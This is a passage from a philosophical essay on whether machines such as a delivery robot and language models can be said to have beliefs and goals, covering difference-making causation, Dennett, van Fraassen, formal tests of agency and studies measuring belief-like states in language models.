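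For example, his intention to vote "yes" makes the difference to his raising his arm in a committee. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, write such conditions with the symbol □→, where P □→ Q means that if P were the case, Q would be. Let D stand for "goes by the courtyard". For the robot, the conditions are

¬Br □→ ¬Dr

Br □→ Dr

On an ordinary morning, both conditions probably hold. If the robot had not believed that the corridor was blocked, it would have taken the corridor. If it had believed this while carrying a heavier parcel, it would still have gone round. But on a morning when its battery was low and it was heading for the charger in the courtyard anyway, the first condition fails, and the receptionist's explanation is wrong. The test can't pick out one of two reasons when each would have been enough, as with the poisoner's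 two motives, and List and Menzies leave such cases aside.

Both conditions can hold on a morning when the robot believes that the corridor is clear and drives straight down it. To explain an actual detour, we therefore have to add that the robot believed the corridor was blocked. So the conditions don't let the agnostic avoid a commitment to the existence of beliefs.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised an objection that applies to the robot. If its physical state is enough to bring about the detour, there seems to be nothing left for a belief to cause. List and Menzies answer with Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon trained to peck at red things. The pigeon pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson was enough for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked if it had been scarlet, so the redness made the difference.

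Their other example is a real experiment in which Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many different patterns of individual firings produce the same overall rate, and so realise the same intention. If the exact pattern that occurred had not, another would presumably have realised the intention, and the monkey would have reached for the same target. List and Menzies therefore conclude that the intention, rather than the exact pattern, made the difference.

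Similarly, the robot's memory may record each ladder's position to the nearest centimetre. If a decorator had put one a centimetre to the left, the contents of the memory would have been different, but the robot would still have taken the corridor to be blocked and gone round. Someone who cited the exact contents would miss this. But suppose a fault makes the robot go round only when an obstacle is in one particular square of its map, and drive into obstacles anywhere else. The robot would then resemble a pigeon trained to peck only at crimson, and the belief that the corridor was blocked would not make the difference to whether it went round. Engineers could move the ladders to find out whether the robot had this fault.

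Kim could object that a cause has to produce its effect, not just make a difference to it. List and Menzies reply that nobody has given a clear account of production, and that being sufficient for an effect is not the same as causing it. A man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, but it makes no difference. Someone who asks what turned the robot's wheels still needs to hear about the current in its motors, but the visitor asked why it went by the courtyard and not along the corridor.

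### Beliefs and centres of gravity

Dennett also accepts that the robot has beliefs, but he compares them to centres of gravity, which are abstract points and not parts of anything. Suppose the robot's wheels are 50 centimetres apart and its centre of gravity is midway between them, 50 centimetres above the ground. If it drives across a slope, it tips over when that point is no longer above the space between the wheels. This happens at an angle θ where

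tan θ = 25/50, so θ ≈ 27°.

If a porter loads a tall crate that raises the robot's centre of gravity to a metre, then tan θ = 25/100 and θ is only about 14°. On a 20° bank, the robot stands when empty and falls when loaded. "It fell because its centre of gravity was too high" is a good explanation, although a technician who opened the robot might find only air at that point.

Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but nobody has any use for it. He thinks we are right to take centres of gravity more seriously because they help us represent real forces, and that beliefs deserve to count as real if they are similarly useful.

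Dennett denies that this leaves beliefs without causal power. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" will attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what passers-by can understand from it will affect the crowd more than changing the colour of the letters. According to Dennett, anyone who has found a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power, which we can test by varying one thing at a time. We could block the robot's corridor with ladders one day and a row of chairs the next, and on the third day lay the ladders flat against the wall so that there is room to pass. If the robot goes round on the first two days and straight on the third, the explanation in terms of belief has passed a fair test.

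The comparison has a weakness. We know exactly how a centre of gravity depends on an object's parts. Along any one direction, its position is

x̄ = (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …),

where the m's are the masses of the parts and the x's are their positions. We have no such formula for getting from a robot's circuits to its beliefs. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, complains that Dennett's notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate, and that he never discusses exactly how beliefs are related to the physical levels below them. Dennett could answer that people used belief successfully long before they knew anything about brains. That is true, but it leaves Engel's question open.

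Dennett's view offers little to someone who is agnostic about whether the robot has beliefs. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, and nobody suspends judgement about whether the robot has a centre of gravity. We might suspend judgement about whether abstract objects exist at all, but Dennett sets that question aside, and it is not specific to robots.

### What the robot would do in other circumstances

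On the pure ascriptivism that Slors defends, ascribing a belief to something means saying what it would do in various circumstances, and the interpreter doesn't decide what it would do. For example, if the robot believes that the corridor is blocked and has to reach a room halfway along, it will try the door at the far end.

Slors accepts that something must make such claims true, but leaves open what it is. In people it might be a state that psychologists could identify by its role, or just a neural process that has no mental description. He quotes with approval Mölder's claim that some physical process must take place whenever somebody acts, even though an explanation in terms of belief doesn't identify the items in that process. Tollon could say the same about machines, and so acknowledge that the detour had a cause without having to name it.

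The receptionist has explained something even if she has only said that the robot went round because it tends to go round. "The glass broke because it was fragile" has the same form, and we learn from it that an ordinary knock was enough, so we needn't look for a hammer. From the receptionist's answer, the visitor learns that no porter pushed the robot, and that it would have used the corridor if it had taken the corridor to be clear. An engineer could give a more complete explanation.

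Slors is not an agnostic either, since he holds that if all the relevant claims are true of a robot, it does believe that the corridor is blocked. An agnostic could accept the same claims but say only that the robot *quasi-believed* this, in Chalmers's sense. Her explanation would then cite a quasi-belief instead of a belief, so the argument would commit her only to the quasi-belief, which she is happy to accept. This is probably Tollon's best response, but it changes the explanation he gives.

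### Accepting a theory without believing it

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen would challenge the premise that an explanation is good only if what it cites is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* sets out his view that science aims at "empirically adequate" theories, which roughly means that whatever they imply about observable things is true. A physicist who accepts a theory of electrons believes that it is empirically adequate and commits herself to working with it, but she need not believe in electrons. She isn't pretending, and she takes the word "electron" literally. She agrees with Quine that there must be electrons if the theory is true, but she has no view on whether it is true.

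The receptionist can still use her theory of the robot's beliefs to explain its behaviour. Newton's theory of gravitation explains the tides, and Bohr's theory of the atom explained the spectrum of hydrogen, although physicists no longer think either is true. Van Fraassen holds that explaining something means answering a question with information from a theory, and that the person who answers speaks from inside the theory. So the receptionist might believe only that her theory fits everything the robot does, including the trips nobody sees. When the visitor asks about the detour, she answers in the theory's terms. This would let Tollon keep both his agnosticism and the word "belief".

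A realist will say that Newton's theory explains the tides because it is nearly right. If someone attributed the tides to a sea god who breathed in and out on schedule, we could use that theory to predict high water, but we would not think it explained the tides. Hilary Putnam argued more generally that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not true. Van Fraassen answered that theories compete, and only those that fit the observable regularities survive. In the same way, the receptionist may have first thought that the robot liked fresh air, and given up the idea when it stayed indoors on a fine day. This explains why she now has a theory that works, but not what about the robot makes this theory work and the other one fail, which anyone who complains that behaviourists leave out causes should want to know.

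Explanations also depend on claims about what would have happened otherwise, and van Fraassen thinks that the truth of such claims depends on what the speaker holds constant. For example, "If Tom were to light the fuse, there would be an explosion" is true if we hold constant that the fuse leads to the gunpowder, but false if we hold constant that Tom is so nervous that he would disconnect it first. Similarly, "If the corridor had been clear, the robot would have used it" may be true if we hold constant that the robot's battery was full, but false if we hold constant that it needed to recharge.

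Claims about what the robot would have done in other circumstances are objectively true or false once we have settled what to hold constant. But to be empirically adequate, a theory only has to fit everything observable that actually happens. If the decorators did block the corridor on Tuesday, the robot's actual behaviour does not include what it would have done that day with the corridor clear. So someone who believes only that the theory fits the robot's actual behaviour has not yet accepted List's two conditions. Running a copy of the robot with the corridor clear would partly make up for this.

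Van Fraassen's agnosticism is about things that we can't observe with our unaided senses, and it isn't clear that beliefs are among them. Suppose an engineer builds a robot that keeps its map as pegs in a board. If the belief that the corridor is blocked is a peg in a certain hole, we can check by looking whether the robot has it. If a belief is a pattern in behaviour, then a theory that fits all the behaviour will be true, so we have no reason to stay agnostic about whether the beliefs it describes exist. Van Fraassen's agnosticism is therefore useful mainly to people who think that belief requires something hidden, such as consciousness or a state too small to see.

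Van Fraassen would also resist List's comparison with gravity. The best explanation we have thought of may be the best of a bad lot, and in his view we can use it without believing it. Someone who believes in gravity but wants to follow van Fraassen about robots therefore needs a reason to treat the two differently. One possible reason is that engineers can explain a robot's movements by its program. List would answer that this explanation and the one in terms of beliefs can both be correct.

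### How the robot believes it, and whether it does

Someone who says she is agnostic about the robot's belief may mean that she doesn't know *how* the belief is realised in the robot. It might be a stored sentence, a mark on a map or a pattern of activity spread over a network. Or she may mean that she takes no position on *whether* the robot has the belief.

The argument leaves open how the belief is realised. In a passage that appears in *Quine on Matters Ontological*, Quine says that a theory that implies that there is a dog can't be true if nothing exists, but could be true in a universe with collies and no spaniels, or with spaniels and no collies. Similarly, someone can accept that the robot has a belief without committing to what kind of state realises it. List and Menzies give a reason why this ignorance need not weaken an explanation. They call a cause "realization-insensitive" if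 it would still have had its effect had something slightly different realised it. If the robot's belief is realization-insensitive, the receptionist can explain the detour without knowing how the belief is realised. But she is assuming that these details don't matter, and she would be wrong about the robot that responds to only one square of its map.

If accepting an explanation means accepting that it is true, someone who explains a robot's behaviour by a belief cannot remain agnostic about whether the robot has that belief. A follower of van Fraassen can remain agnostic by accepting the explanation in a weaker sense. Someone who speaks of quasi-beliefs can also remain agnostic about belief, but not about whether the robot has the quasi-belief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* avoids the difficulty because its reservation is about minds and consciousness. It holds that highly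 capable AI agents represent the world internally, and leaves open whether they do so explicitly or implicitly.

Tollon could therefore say that a robot striker passed because it believed the goalkeeper had the shot covered, and admit that he has no idea what in the robot amounts to that belief. But if he adds that the robot may have had no such belief, he is offering a possible explanation of the pass that he has not yet accepted.

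## Formal tests of whether a system can be treated as an agent

Anyone who explains a machine's behaviour by its beliefs and goals should be able to say what would count against the explanation. Since 2018, several research groups have tried to define mathematically when a system can be treated as an agent. They all face a difficulty like the one Dennett had with his lectern, because someone can always think of a goal that fits the system's behaviour.

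If a stone rolls down a hill, we can say that it wanted to reach the bottom. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that we could also credit it with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a stone. Similarly, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of keeping it at 20 degrees.

To put this mathematically, let a utility function u give each outcome a number. Behaviour is optimal if no other behaviour has a higher expected utility. Two kinds of goal then cause trouble:

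- **Indifference.** If u is zero whatever happens, all behaviour is optimal. Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng noticed this when they were trying to infer goals from behaviour.
- **A made-to-measure goal.** If u is 1 when the system does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise, its actual behaviour is the only optimal behaviour.

The triviality objection is that if "can be treated as an agent" means only "behaves optimally for some goal", it is true of everything. To avoid this, a test has to limit the goals and beliefs that an observer may ascribe, or require more evidence for them.

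### Every deterministic system is ideal for some goal

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, accept the objection and prove a strong version of it. They ask what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent, and take no position on whether a "true" agent must meet further conditions. They argue that even people who think thermostats lack something essential should want to know in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent.

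One formal test considers only a system's outward behaviour, meaning how likely it is to produce each output after any sequence of inputs. The test pairs the system with an imaginary environment that sometimes produces a success signal, which the system cannot see. This environment, which doesn't have to resemble the real one, represents what we take the system to believe about its surroundings, and success represents what we take it to want. We may ascribe this combination of belief and desire to the system if its behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in the imaginary environment.

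The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that for every deterministic system there is an environment of this kind in which its behaviour is the only optimal one. We can imagine that any departure from what the system does would permanently ruin its chances of success. For example, we can treat a stone on a windowsill as an agent that believes it will lose everything if it moves, and we can treat a thermostat or the delivery robot in the same way. Random behaviour can't be uniquely optimal, because if a mixture of behaviours is optimal, each behaviour in the mixture is optimal too.

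McGregor and colleagues call this a "no-go theorem" because it is a problem for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They suspect that such contrived beliefs will rarely if ever help to explain a real agent. But their framework provides no way to rank ascriptions, so it gives us no reason to prefer the receptionist's explanation to a contrived one.

The test restricts how ascribed beliefs may change. If an ascription fits a system now, an updated version of it will fit after the next input. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, except that it also depends on the goal ascribed to the system. Suppose a delivery robot has pushed a tissue sample through a hatch and can't see whether it landed in the laboratory, as it does nine times out of ten. The robot is also carrying a duplicate. If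 the first sample arrived, the robot has already succeeded and nothing it does now matters, so it should act as if the sample had gone astray. An observer who infers the robot's beliefs from its actions may conclude that it is sure the sample is lost, although the evidence favours the opposite. The observer can avoid this conclusion by ascribing a slightly different goal, in which only the first success counts.

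### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make the agent explanation compete with a rival. A *device*, in their sense, is a system that we describe by a rule leading from inputs to outputs. We describe an *agent* by a goal, and assume that it usually does what would best achieve that goal. The observer works out how probable the system's behaviour would be on each hypothesis and applies Bayes' rule:

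P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)]

Suppose we watch the delivery robot make ten moves while the decorators shift their ladders about. On the agent hypothesis, it wants to deliver its parcel by the shortest clear route, and this gives each move we see a probability of 0.9. On the device hypothesis, it follows a timetable, which gives each move a probability of 0.6. If the moves are independent on either hypothesis, the behaviour favours agency by

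(0.9 / 0.6)¹⁰ = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58.

If we started with odds of 20 to 1 against agency, they are now 58 to 20 in favour, or about 2.9 to 1, which is a probability of roughly 74 per cent. Orseau and colleagues start from even odds, which would make the probability 98 per cent. Somebody who started at 100 to 1 against would still think the robot was probably a device.

Each hypothesis covers many possible goals or rules, and the observer has to decide how to weight them. One option is to give a weight of 2^(−ℓ) to a goal or rule that takes ℓ bits to describe. If a goal tailored to the observed behaviour takes 100 bits to describe, it starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. The observer can still consider it, but a much shorter description that fits the behaviour equally well will outweigh it.

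This fits the case of a falling stone, which follows a parabola. The goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why the stone takes that path and not another, so we do better with Newton's laws. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if the room is too cold" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". The three-state delivery robot is probably borderline too. But a robot that plans routes over eleven floors may be more like one of the programs in AlphaGo, the system that learned to play Go. A full description of that program's rule is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

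Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. The possible devices chose each move based on the previous move and whatever was directly in front of them. The possible agents headed for a balloon but sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was more than 900 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles, the device explanation was much more probable.

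In a more revealing test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned away to another. If the observer considered only agents that kept to a single goal, the evidence favored the device explanation by a factor of about a trillion. If the observer allowed for agents that could change goals, the evidence favored the agent explanation by a factor of about 700 trillion. The triangle's path was the same in both cases, so the result depended on what the observer thought an agent might do.

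Considering every possible program and weighting each by its length does not remove the need for such choices. Some of those programs work out the best way to achieve a goal, so we can redescribe any agent as a device, and the description grows only by the fixed length of a general planning program. This limits how much better the agent explanation can do than the device explanation. The researchers suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. Because this could make everything look like an agent, they propose doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. This may be sensible, but it is another choice by the observer.

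### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. It does not classify the system as an agent or a device.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. It can see where the cheese is, and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. To test the hypothesis that it wants the cheese, we consider every possible rate of success, from always getting the cheese to never getting it. For each rate we take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as not to assume anything else about the mouse. We then choose the model that predicts the mouse best, which here is one that runs towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The score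 is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's moves, minus the same figure for guessing:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½ ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. If the delivery robot has two routes and picks the shorter clear one on nine trips out of ten, it scores about 0.37. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

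Indifference is no longer a problem. A mouse that cared about nothing would have no reason to prefer one move to another, so assuming indifference predicts no better than guessing and scores zero. To exclude goals invented to fit the system's behavior, the observer considers only goals about chosen outcomes, such as who has the cheese, and not goals about the system's own movements. Without this restriction, any deterministic system would get the highest possible score for the goal of moving exactly as it does.

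Achieving an easy goal also provides less evidence that a system is pursuing it. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues measured how strongly perfect performance on a goal indicated that the system was pursuing that goal. The score was 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but 18.9 when it stretched for four squares along two edges. When a computer searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed at around 35, because the system always headed for the nearest part of the target and so looked as if it were pursuing a narrower goal.

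Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, look for cases that the measure handles badly. They first replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese, but accept that the measure may already deal with this case. A stone that can't move does nothing to bring the cheese nearer, so it correctly scores zero. Their harder example replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it runs, so running at random serves the goal of ending up in the black hole as well as any plan does. They think that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we model the situation. If we treat all its routes as equally good ways of being swallowed, it also scores zero. That score seems right to me only in the sense that the mouse's movements are no evidence of what it wants, which is how MacDermott and colleagues recommend reading it.

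A stone that can move is a harder case. Suppose we place one on a slope that may descend to the left or right, treat the direction it rolls as its decision, and ask whether it reaches the valley. The stone always rolls towards the valley, just as the perfect mouse always runs to the cheese, so it also scores 0.69.

The thermostat's score depends on which goals we consider. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and too hot the other half. A working thermostat scores 0.69 for the goal of keeping it comfortable. If the thermostat jams with the heating on, it does the right thing only half the time and scores zero for that goal. But it scores a perfect 0.69 for the goal of making the room as hot as possible.

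### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

We might expect to do better by looking inside the machine. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that we know all its inner states and how each input changes them. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which someone must act on clues about a situation that they can't observe directly. Like McCarthy, Biehl and Virgo assign beliefs to inner states, but their beliefs are probabilities. If m is a state of the machine, ψ(m) is the set of probabilities that we take it to stand for. The assignment must meet two conditions:

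1. When an input moves the machine from m to m′, Bayes' rule must lead from ψ(m) to ψ(m′).
2. In state m, the machine must do whatever is best according to ψ(m) and the goal we have ascribed to it.

Suppose we take the delivery robot to begin each trip with a belief of 0.2 that the corridor is blocked. We also take it to assume that its sensor detects 80 per cent of real obstacles and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of clear corridors. If the sensor reports an obstacle, the robot should move to a state that stands for

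(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8.

If the sensor reports nothing, the same calculation gives 0.05. Suppose the corridor takes two minutes if clear and twelve if blocked, because the robot has to turn back, while the courtyard always takes five. If the robot's belief that the corridor is blocked is 0.8, it should expect the corridor to take ten minutes and choose the courtyard. If that belief is 0.05, it should expect two and a half minutes and choose the corridor. A robot that does this passes the test. If its inner state were the same in both cases, this interpretation would fail, since one state can't stand for both 0.8 and 0.05.

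But other interpretations may succeed. If we take the robot to assume that false alarms occur in 20 per cent of clear corridors, its state after an alarm stands for a belief of 0.5 that the corridor is blocked. It should then expect the corridor to take seven minutes, and going round is still best. So we can interpret the same robot, with the same program, as either 80 or 50 per cent sure of a blockage. Biehl and Virgo require its beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so we can't choose between these interpretations by testing the sensor. On their definition, an agent is a system together with an interpretation of this kind.

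Conditions on a machine's internal states restrict which beliefs we can ascribe to it, but they don't exclude the stone either. We can treat the stone as a machine with one state and one output, staying where it is, and say that it is certain of the only possibility it considers and that nothing matters to it. Its belief then never needs updating, and staying put is as good as anything else. The thermostat also passes, with more interesting beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. Yet a sophisticated robot could fail if it updated its beliefs only approximately, because the definition requires exact agreement with Bayes' rule.

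### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. By this definition, an experiment could rule out a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If we ascribed to the rock the goal of stopping the water, its behaviour would be perfect, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

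Kenton and colleagues criticise Orseau, McGill and Legg for considering only what a system actually does, which might lead them to mistake a rock for an agent. They add that if a system makes a single choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already so short that ascribing a goal can't shorten it. Their own test works even then, since we can check whether the choice would change if its consequences did.

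Their main example is another mouse, this time on ice. It goes the way it means to go with probability 0.75, and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it tries to go left. We now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and let the mouse find this out over many trials. The chances are reversed, and a mouse that wants the cheese will start to go left. If we also change the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, it should go back to trying to go right. A rule such as "always go right" would not produce these changes.

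The same method can separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. We could decide whether the mouse gets the cheese regardless of where it ends up. If it then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. Engineers could use the same test to find out whether the delivery robot wants to be in the courtyard or just to reach the laboratory.

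The rolling stone that scored as well as the perfect mouse fails this test, because it would still roll down if a chute at the foot of the slope carried everything back to the top. The thermostat also fails, because if we replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat passes when it is considered together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about programs that learn by trial and error. Once training ends and the program is fixed, it generally won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different program in a different world.

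Whether the delivery robot passes the test depends on its design. The three-state robot would still go through the courtyard whenever it detected an obstacle in the corridor, even if the courtyard no longer led to the laboratory. A robot that planned its routes from a map would change its route once it had an updated map, so it could pass the test by itself.

Including the creation process makes sense when we want to know where a system's apparent goals come from, but it can also make the stone part of a system that passes the test. If a plumber had cut the stone to fit the pipe, she would have cut a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the stone and the plumber together would pass. Most people would say that only the plumber was an agent. We therefore have to decide where the system ends before we can test whether it adapts.

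The method is also hard to carry out. The experimenter has to change the effects of the system's actions and make sure that the system can learn about the change, since a robot might fail only because its map is out of date. The proof that the method correctly identifies agents assumes that agents always choose optimally, which real agents don't.

### What the observer has to choose

The proposals differ in the evidence they need and in what they leave to the observer.

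| Proposal | Evidence needed | What the observer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Observed behaviour and a model of the surroundings | Possible goals and rules, and their initial probabilities |
| McGregor and colleagues | Behaviour after every possible sequence of inputs | Which of the many permissible ascriptions to use |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Behaviour, and the means to try other behaviour in the same surroundings | The decisions and outcomes to measure |
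| Biehl and Virgo | Inner states and how inputs change them | The hidden situation and the goal |
| Kenton and colleagues | Interventions that change what actions do | The variables, and where the system ends |

None of these tests answers the triviality objection without some choice by the observer. Kenton and colleagues come closest, because they can exclude an ordinary stone without first deciding which goals are reasonable. But they acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the observer includes. For example, if a real decision is missing from the model, the method may label the effects of that decision as decisions. MacDermott and colleagues add that we can describe a mouse with or without separate variables for the rules that govern it and its surroundings, and that Kenton's method finds an agent only when those variables are included.

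Abel and colleagues argue that any test of agency depends on decisions about where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. They call these decisions a *reference frame*, and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to one. In physics, a passenger walking along a train likewise has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both are objective. Physicists have a rule for converting one speed into the other, but nobody has such a rule for agency, and Abel and colleagues leave the exact definition of a frame to later work.

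They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. We have good reasons to count a robot's wheels, but not the corridor floor, as part of the robot. They themselves suggest that Dennett's approach could become a principle for choosing frames by how well the frames help us predict or explain.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat. Another is that a second mouse may be after the same cheese. Each mouse then has to consider what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. These are serious practical problems, but we could tell some of the goals apart by swapping the cheese for bread, and a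 calculation can have a correct answer even if it is too hard to finish.

It also matters when the observer chooses the possible goals. The stone's wish to convince us that it is a stone is empty because we made it up after seeing what the stone did. If we list the possible goals before the robot sets out, its behaviour may fit none of them, and we don't control whether it does, even though we chose the list. If somebody objects to our list, we can repeat the test with theirs, much as McCarthy accepted a belief only if every reasonably good scheme ascribed it.

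Recent papers have borrowed from these proposals without settling on one. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on Kenton and colleagues' definition. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree, and asks both whether it is useful to describe a system in terms of beliefs and goals and whether the system adapts robustly to achieve coherent goals in a range of environments. *Math for AI safety* (September 2026) still invited mathematicians to find definitions of goals and beliefs that would make them measurable in an AI system. It suggests starting with an agent as something that maximises expected utility or as something that actively predicts.

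## How well ascribed beliefs and goals predict language models

In 2025 Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman proposed that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. *Where is the Mind?* explains that, on this account, a good interpretation must be tractable as well as accurate. An interpretation that predicted a chatbot perfectly but took a thousand pages to state would presumably fail. We can test whether a language model has beliefs by measuring how good the predictions are, although "well enough" leaves the standard open. Someone who is agnostic about whether the model has beliefs can use the same measurements as evidence of quasi-beliefs.

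### A name that nobody had used before

Many people deny that language models believe anything. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares them to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops this view before raising a problem for it. A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because the original did, even if the copier was running by accident. New sentences can also get their meaning from what people have written. If a simple program takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name at random, it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but still meaningful because its words and grammar come from people.

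A name the model has just invented is harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and state true facts about them without saying who they were. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet in defence of the third estate, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever called him that, so the name could not have inherited its reference from the training text.

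Perhaps the name gets its reference from somebody else's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider those of the model's trainers, its builders, the user and the reader. If the user's intentions mattered, the name would refer to nobody when a random process typed the same request, which seems wrong. If the builders' intentions mattered, two identical models could differ in whether their words meant anything, because one team had wanted a chatbot and the other a tool for measuring how probable sentences are. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* nevertheless defends an account based on the designers' intentions. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising candidate, but if the reader's intentions matter, it is hard to explain why a sentence the wind forms in the sand means nothing.

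It is simpler to say that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This also predicts that if we asked where Marion Starlight was born, the model would say Arras. Interpretivists count this as direct evidence of intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretivism might be right should become a little more confident that the model has intentions. But their argument rests on one example, so we can't tell from it how often such predictions succeed.

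### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured how well such predictions worked for nine models. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolves among them, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two groups would have the higher average result.

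They asked sixteen separate questions about each case. Three were about likelihood, and asked for a number, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these simply asked what to do, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other twelve came in matched groups of three. If *p* is the probability that the patient is ill, one group works like this:

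- **A threshold.** Screen the patient if *p* is at least a third.
- **A bet.** Win two points if the patient is ill and lose one if not. The bet is worth taking if 2*p* > 1 − *p*, which means that *p* is more than a third.
- **A cost.** Missing an ill patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. Screening is worthwhile if 2*p* > 1 − *p*, so again *p* must be more than a third.

The other groups used thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent, with matching bets and costs. Someone who has a definite degree of belief and wants the best average result should give the same answer to all three questions in a group.

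Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all sixteen answers to a case. This number represents how strongly the model believes that the patient is ill. If P is the chance that the model says yes to a particular question, their equation is

ln [P / (1 − P)] = α + β ln [*z* / (1 − *z*)].

They estimated α and β for each question from the model's answers to other cases. Together these set the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β alone sets how sharply it switches. Suppose it switches when *z* is a third. If β is 4, it will say yes 94 per cent of the time when *z* is a half and 6 per cent of the time when *z* is a fifth. If β is 1, the figures are 67 and 33 per cent, and we can predict what the model will do much less reliably from what it believes.

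The equation also protects the test against the triviality objection. Without some restriction, one number could fit any behaviour, since its digits could list the answers. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so a stronger belief that the patient is ill must always make screening more likely. They also tie *z* to the model's stated probabilities, which should equal *z* on average.

### What the number predicted

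To test the equation, Smolin and Wilder took new cases, estimated *z* from the three answers about likelihood, and predicted the thirteen decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions and predicted the answers about likelihood. They scored the predictions by how often the equation put a pair of cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. For less capable models, the scores were much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible curve, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

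These predictions used an α and β for each question, so an observer had already seen the model answer that question about other patients. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder estimated the equation from two of the three kinds of question, such as thresholds and bets, and predicted the answers to the third. They also estimated it from two subjects and predicted the third, and then did both at once. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, they were much worse than the earlier predictions.

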